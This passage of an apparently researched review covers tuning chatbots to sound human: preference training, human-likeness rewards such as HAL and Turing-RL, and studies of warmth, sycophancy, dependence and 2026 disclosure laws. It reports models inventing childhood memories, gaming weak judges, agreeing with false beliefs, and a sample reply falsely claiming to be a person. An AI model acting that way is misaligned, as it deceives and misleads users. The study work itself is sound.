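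The voters also never saw a real person's answer. They compared each tuned model with its original version, whose answers often included a phrase like "I'm just an AI". Suppose the original Llama model gave such a disclaimer on half of the questions, and voters always picked the tuned model's answer in those cases. The tuned model would then need to win only 79% of the remaining votes to reach 89.6% overall. Style probably mattered too, but its effect can't be separated from that of the disclaimers in these results.

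The 500 test questions came from the same process as the training questions, so they don't show how the models would handle a real user's problem. Most voters were high-school students who weren't native English speakers. If 2,000 votes were split evenly among three models, the margins of error would be only 2 to 3 points, but more votes from the same group wouldn't show what other readers think. Çalık and Akkus removed emojis before the vote to avoid giving away which model was which. The tuned Llama model uses many emojis in its published conversations, so its users would see a style the voters didn't judge.

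The training encouraged models to invent personal experiences, as a sample pair shows. The chosen answer includes advice from a grandmother, while the rejected one states that the model has no personal experiences. When asked about a favourite childhood memory, one tuned model described a beach holiday at about age eight, with siblings, a sandcastle competition and a sudden storm. The answer probably seems human because it claims human experiences, even though, at about 200 words, it is far longer than most people would type in a casual chat.

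Some pairs have simpler faults. In one, the question is about the best part of a daily routine, but the chosen answer includes a statement that it comes from a chatbot, and the rejected answer is about why the model doesn't watch films. Reading a hundred random pairs before training would probably reveal problems like these.

### Training on what people wrote

A model can learn more directly from examples of human writing. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next line in everyday conversations, using 76,052 examples from 11,118 written dialogues. Two annotators then compared 100 lines from each model with the lines people had written and picked the more natural and appropriate line in each pair.

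| Training | Average log-probability of the real line | Model's line beat the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| SFT on real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real lines, with reasoning first | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

Plain SFT came close to 50%, the score at which the model's lines would be as acceptable as real ones. The gap between SFT and the version with reasoning is too small to mean much with 100 lines.

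In the version with reasoning, the model writes a thought z before its reply. For a conversation x and the person's real reply y, training uses the fact that:

ln p(y|x) = ln(average of p(y|x, z)) ≥ average of ln p(y|x, z)

Both averages are over the thoughts the model might write. Suppose there are two equally likely thoughts, and the real reply has probability 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The left side is ln 0.25 = −1.39, and the right side is (ln 0.4 + ln 0.1)/2 = −1.61. Training raises the right side by making the real reply more likely after each thought and by making the more helpful thoughts more common.

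The judge, another copy of the 3-billion-parameter model, scored how well a line matched the meaning and information of the real line. Its scores rose throughout training while the lines became long, repetitive and overly accommodating. Some listed several possible replies in brackets. When Gandhi and colleagues added a reward based on length, the model exploited the judge in other ways.

Imitating people has a different weakness, because people often know things that the model doesn't. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, found this problem in hotel managers' replies to online reviews. One motel manager explained that the motel had been fully booked and all the cheaper rooms had gone, which the guest's review didn't mention. A model trained to produce that reply from the review alone learns to make up facts about bookings.

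Wang and Ge had GPT-4 extract such facts from each reply and add them to the training prompt, so the model learned to use facts it had been given. The same method could work for "oh no, the leeds one??" if the training prompt included a note that the friend had applied for a job in Leeds.

For the preference pairs, they used the manager's reply as the chosen one and had GPT-4 write a worse reply, drawing on earlier research on customer complaints. For example, explanations and remedies work better than sympathy when a guest complains mainly about slow or inflexible procedures, so GPT-4 wrote a reply with more sympathy than explanation. The tuned model had a win rate of 71.8% in people's overall assessments.

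However, people wrote all the chosen replies and GPT-4 wrote all the rejected ones, so the model could have learned to avoid GPT-4's style instead of which complaints call for sympathy. That would weaken the test of the customer-service theory but might help a team that wants human-like text. The choice of examples also affects style. Wang and Ge took most of their training data from the longest replies to negative reviews, up to 400 words, which would be poor examples for a model meant to text like a friend.

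### Learning from professional edits

Comparing a paragraph with its edited version isolates style better than comparing two separate answers, because an edit usually keeps the meaning and changes the wording. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs that a language model had drafted and professional writers had improved by removing problems such as clichés and unnecessary explanation. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after the edit.

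The team trained reward models on 1,000 of these pairs. The best one matched 74% of 4,729 judgements of writing quality, while leading general-purpose models at the time did little better than guessing. One of those models rated its own paragraph above a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained a separate model to find weak phrases in a draft, suggest changes and rewrite the paragraph. It produced several revisions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than a point. Using the edits to rank revisions also avoids a weakness of DPO, which can make a model less likely to produce either version when the two share most of their words.

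These edits teach good prose, but a professional editor would probably correct the lower-case letters and missing punctuation that make a text sound like a friend's. To teach a casual register, a team could ask people to rewrite the model's replies as they would send them. The team would then need to check that people hadn't added stories of their own.

### Using human-likeness as the reward

In early chatbot studies from 2019 and 2020, Natasha Jaques and colleagues let people chat with bots online, then trained new models on the recorded conversations. They rewarded signs that a conversation was going well, such as laughter and positive sentiment, and used a KL penalty to limit drift from the pretrained model. People may laugh at a reply that no person would write, so these rewards measure engagement more than human-likeness.

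Several recent projects reward human-likeness directly. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, started with 557 of Jones and Bergen's Turing-test games. GPT-5 compared the human and machine conversations in each game and gave reasons for its guess about which was human. The team reduced these reasons to 32 traits and then 16. GPT-5 rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, and a formula combined the ratings A into a score:

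score = W₁A₁ + W₂A₂ + … + W₁₆A₁₆ + b

Fitting a logistic regression gave the weights W and the constant b that best separated people from machines. The score classified 77% of conversations correctly. Brief, casual replies had the largest weight, 1.37, followed by small typos and informal grammar at 0.71. Natural, idiomatic phrasing had a weight of −0.73, although GPT-5 had listed it as a sign of a human writer. Raising the rating for typos from 2 to 4 adds 1.42 points to the score, while the same increase for idiomatic phrasing subtracts 1.45.

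A negative weight can make sense in a formula for telling people from machines, because the models in those games were meant to sound human and may have overdone some of the traits. But it makes less sense in a training target, because a model can raise its score by writing less naturally.

Hasan and colleagues used the score to build 7,175 preference pairs of conversations in which a model played a medical patient, then trained seven models with DPO. To test one of them, a Qwen model, 69 people played doctors and chatted with two simulated patients at a time. The tuned model had a win rate of 61.8%, compared with 53.6% for the original Qwen and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. With only about 200 comparisons per model, the gap between the two Qwen models could be due to chance. The tuned model's ratings also became more uniform on some traits, including brevity. They found no consistent loss on two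 tests of emotional intelligence but didn't test instruction-following, where Çalık and Akkus found the largest losses.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to imitate particular people. Developers can use such a model to test a chatbot without recruiting users, but someone could also use it to impersonate a person. The method, Turing-RL, gives the model some of a person's past messages and has it write that person's next one. A judge model then compares this message with the real one and gives a score s from 1 to 7. A score of 4 means the judge can't tell which is real, and higher scores mean it thinks the model's message is the real one. The reward is:

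(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The team started with SFT on real messages, then used GRPO with a penalty for messages that were too long or too short. Judge scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn the same reward, 0.67. The team added this cap after early experiments produced messages that the judge rated as much more human than the real ones.

In the final test, 360 people tried to pick the real message. The table shows how often they picked the model's message instead.

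| Training | Messages to a chatbot | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 49% | 41% |
| SFT, then a reward for matching the real message's content | 50% | 52% |
| SFT, then Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, both rewards brought the model close to 50%. For messages to a chatbot, the SFT model was already close to 50%, and Turing-RL reached 57%, with a margin of 5 points. Wang and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it means readers found the imitation more convincing than the real person. Even with the cap, a score of 5 gets more reward than a score of 4. A cap at 4 would fit the goal better, though the team doesn't report trying one.

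The reward for matching content did far better in Turing-RL than in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. Turing-RL's judge, which also supplied this reward, has 397 billion parameters, while theirs has 3 billion. Turing-RL's SFT stage and length penalty probably helped too. Gandhi and colleagues also found that their model's tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge. So their result is good evidence against using a small, weak judge, but not against using judges in general.

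Wang and colleagues also tried Gandhi and colleagues' method of rewarding reasoning that made the real message more likely. It did worse than either of the judge's rewards, but Wang and colleagues had left out the part of the method that trains directly on the real message, because training was more stable without it. The two studies therefore don't show which approach is better.

Even a strong model can fail as a judge if it hasn't been trained for the task. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a companion chatbot from the company NatureSelect. They first asked leading general-purpose models whether a reply came from a person and used the answer as the reward. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became strange.

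They then trained their own judge on messages from people and from models. Some of the human messages came from pairs of annotators who had chatted for four or five days. When the judge was given only single replies, the chatbot learned to write lines that sounded human but didn't fit the conversation. The team therefore added conversations in which a model had written the last reply, and others in which the user's last message came from a different conversation. Zhang and colleagues report large improvements, but they were evaluating their own company's product, so their account of the failures is more useful to other teams than those results.

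### A checklist for conversational tuning

Some failures, such as repeated phrases, can be seen only by comparing many replies. In Çalık and Akkus's study, two of the published answers from the tuned models start with "You know", as does one of the chosen answers in the training data.

A team should run the same few hundred prompts through the old and new models and compare the replies with real messages. The prompts should include serious questions, requests for personal stories and instructions with a strict format.

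| Failure | How it shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Forced slang | Casual phrases in serious or technical answers, such as "this crazy cool phenomenon" for quantum entanglement | Add pairs in which the plainer reply wins |
| Invented experience | The model claims a family, a childhood or a past job when someone asks for a story | Remove chosen replies that claim a past |
| Invented shared knowledge | The reply mentions a fact that nobody gave the model | Put the facts the writer knew into the training prompt |
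| Repeated phrases | The same openings, jokes or closing questions appear far more often than in real messages | Use examples from more writers, or stop training earlier |
| Lost accuracy | More wrong answers than the old model gave to the same questions | Add pairs in which a casual but wrong answer loses |
| Missed instructions | The reply ignores a word limit or required format | Add casual replies that follow strict instructions |
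| Excessive brevity | One-line replies to questions that need an explanation | Match the length of real replies to similar messages |
| Poor fit with the conversation | The reply sounds natural alone but contradicts an earlier message | Show the judge the whole conversation |
| Exaggerated human-likeness | Readers pick the model over real people well above 50% of the time | Cap the reward, or use an earlier version of the model |

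## Deciding how human-like the text should be

Human-like text can be comforting and easy to read, but some ways of producing it make a model less accurate or its users more dependent on it. Most of the evidence covers several traits at once, such as casual wording and sympathy, so the effect of any one trait is often unclear.

### Comfort, engagement and practice

Some people report comfort from human-like chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad in which users of the companion chatbot Replika compared their relationship with it to a human friendship and said they felt understood. These people had chosen a companion chatbot, so their accounts don't show how others would react.

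A chatbot can also comfort people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 391 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic chatbot, which supported their views, or a neutral one, which offered several perspectives. Both chatbots had the same instructions on tone and format. People rated the sycophantic chatbot higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), but not significantly higher on practical advice.

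In another of their experiments, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to keep using the sycophantic one, often because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. The chatbots had identical instructions on tone, so this is weak evidence for making a chatbot's wording more human-like.

Evidence on engagement is mixed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) adjusted a model's internal signals to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate setting. At the highest setting, people liked the model less, perhaps because it displayed too much emotion or claimed to have lived through things. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective persona lower on respect than a strongly sycophantic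 one (3.66 against 4.47), but had about as many exchanges with it (3.57 against 3.28 per discussion).

Realism matters most for practice partners and simulated research participants. In Hasan and colleagues' study, people playing doctors tended to prefer the simulated patients tuned to seem human, but this preference doesn't show that practising with them improves skills. A simulated participant also has to respond as real people would, but Binz and colleagues found that giving a model details about a person barely improved its predictions.

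### Do users prefer a human-like tone?

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured tone with a score called HumT. It uses GPT-2 to compare how likely a text is with a person or a thing as the speaker:

HumT = ln((P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)) / P("It said" + text))

If the combined probability of "he" and "she" is twice the probability of "it", the score is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. "Hello!" gets a positive score, and computer code gets a negative one. Texts with high scores tend to use "I" and warm language. Chat models' replies score higher than ordinary web text but lower than people's answers to the same questions.

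The team applied the score to more than 400,000 examples from datasets of preferences and real use. On average, preferred replies scored lower than rejected replies to the same prompts. The gap was widest in PRISM, at about 0.04, so preferred replies there were roughly 4% less human-like on this scale (e^0.04 ≈ 1.04). For greetings, people seemed to prefer more human-like replies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

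Comparing replies to the same prompt controls for topic but not for quality. In one pair, the rejected reply to a coding question began "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred one went straight to several solutions. People may have preferred it for its content. The score also covers only the first 300 characters of a reply, where pleasantries are most likely to appear.

For a more direct test, the team used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply was the less human-like one. They then picked 500 new prompts where the trained model's replies scored clearly lower than the original's. People preferred the trained model's reply 40% of the time and the original's 36%. The margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the plainer tone probably didn't lower approval much, but the test doesn't show that people prefer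 it. Some annotators liked the original's friendliness, while others disliked a machine apologizing.

### Warmth and accuracy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style changes the content of a model's answers. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and used GPT-4o to make each one warmer while keeping its facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites, then asked them general, medical and conspiracy-related questions with known answers.

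The original models were wrong 4 to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions made more errors, and the gap depended on what else the user's message contained.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| An emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

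The paper's abstract puts the increase at 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.

Several checks suggest that the warm style caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in error rates from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The team also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the problem. Asking for warmth in a prompt also raised errors, but by less and not as consistently.

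However, "warm" covered several traits. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* prompted GPT-4o to rewrite replies as the user's closest friend would write them, with empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings, informal wording and an inclusive "we". Validation seems the most likely reason the fine-tuned models agreed with false beliefs, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other traits. Fine-tuning another model on replies rewritten only to be informal would help separate them.

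One warm model answered a question about Scottish politics by apologising for an earlier mix-up, though there had been no earlier message. The team suggests training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but hasn't tested whether this would keep a model accurate.

### Friendly wording and sycophantic advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, separated the effect of friendly wording from the effect of agreement. They asked 804 people to imagine being in a conflict that Reddit users had judged to be their fault. Each person read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. According to the study's 2025 preprint, GPT-4o also rewrote the replies in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend without changing their content.

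People who read an approving reply rated themselves about 62% higher on being in the right and were 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. The friendly style had no significant effect on either.

This is compatible with the warmth experiments. Making a fixed reply friendlier may do no harm, but training a model to be friendly can change which replies it gives.

In a live version, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The effects were in the same direction but smaller, at 25% and 10%. People also rated the approving chatbot's replies about 9% higher for quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Training on such ratings would therefore reward approval, which may have contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

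The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live version, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. The researchers also measured intentions right after a single conversation, which doesn't show what people later did.

### Dependence over several weeks

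In their longest experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those given a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks.

Most people were still more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but this gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a 7-point scale. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70), although it spent about as much time with other people. Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. The trial held tone constant, so it doesn't show whether a more human-like style would add to these effects. It also doesn't show whether they would grow after three weeks.

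Even ordinary chatbots may change where people look for support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that a month of routine conversation with an AI shifted people's preferences, without any special emotional design. In the relationship-seeking experiments, relationship-seeking replies increased people's distress at separation and their desire for future companionship, even as they felt less understood.

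*The User-In-Context Framework* describes a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that compared chatbots using text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. Both the mode and the type of conversation influenced users' emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent. But the researchers couldn't assign these views at random, so trust may not have caused the dependence.

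### One reply with four different traits

Most of these studies combine human-like traits that a designer can choose separately. Suppose a user writes, "third rejection this month. are you even a real person?" The replies below offer the same help, but each has a different trait.

| Trait | Reply | What it falsely claims |
|---|---|---|
| Informal wording | "nope, i'm an AI. three in a month is a lot. want me to look at your cv?" | Nothing |
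| Warmth | "I am an AI. Three rejections in a month must be exhausting, and you don't have to sort this out alone. Would you like me to review your CV?" | Nothing |
| Feelings or a past | "I am an AI. I was rejected three times in one month, and it made me miserable. Would you like me to review your CV?" | That the AI has applied for jobs and felt miserable |
| Concealment | "Yes, I am a real person. Three rejections in one month is a lot. Would you like me to review your CV?" | That the AI is a person |

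The first reply shows that a designer can use casual wording without hiding that the text comes from an AI. Formal wording doesn't prevent such concealment, since the last reply is formal and still hides its source.

For a general assistant, informal wording is the easiest of these traits to justify. In the advice experiment, even a friendly style that combined informal wording with warmth didn't significantly change people's judgements. Before adopting a warmer model, a team could add a sad remark or a wrong guess to a few hundred factual questions and compare its errors with the old model's.

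A model that writes casually may claim to have had a childhood, as one of Çalık and Akkus's models did, or claim to be human. To prevent this, a team can add preference pairs in which both replies are casual but the one that makes such a claim is marked as rejected.

A simulated patient needs an invented past, because a trainee has to be able to ask about symptoms and family. The exercise still works if the trainee knows the patient is an AI. The same applies to a simulated research participant, provided researchers don't present its answers as a real person's.

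### Disclosure rules in late 2026

The European and Californian rules focus on whether chatbots conceal that they are AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires a clear notice that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

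China's interim measures on human-like AI interaction came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). According to Just Security, they apply to services for the Chinese public that both simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating and sustain an emotional interaction. Ordinary customer service and question-answering tools are exempt, so casual wording alone probably wouldn't bring an assistant under the rules. Article 19 requires a convenient way for users to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

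Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them from flattery. In another experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 801 people read advice labelled as written by either a person or an AI. They trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but the label did not significantly affect how much approving advice changed their judgement of the conflict.
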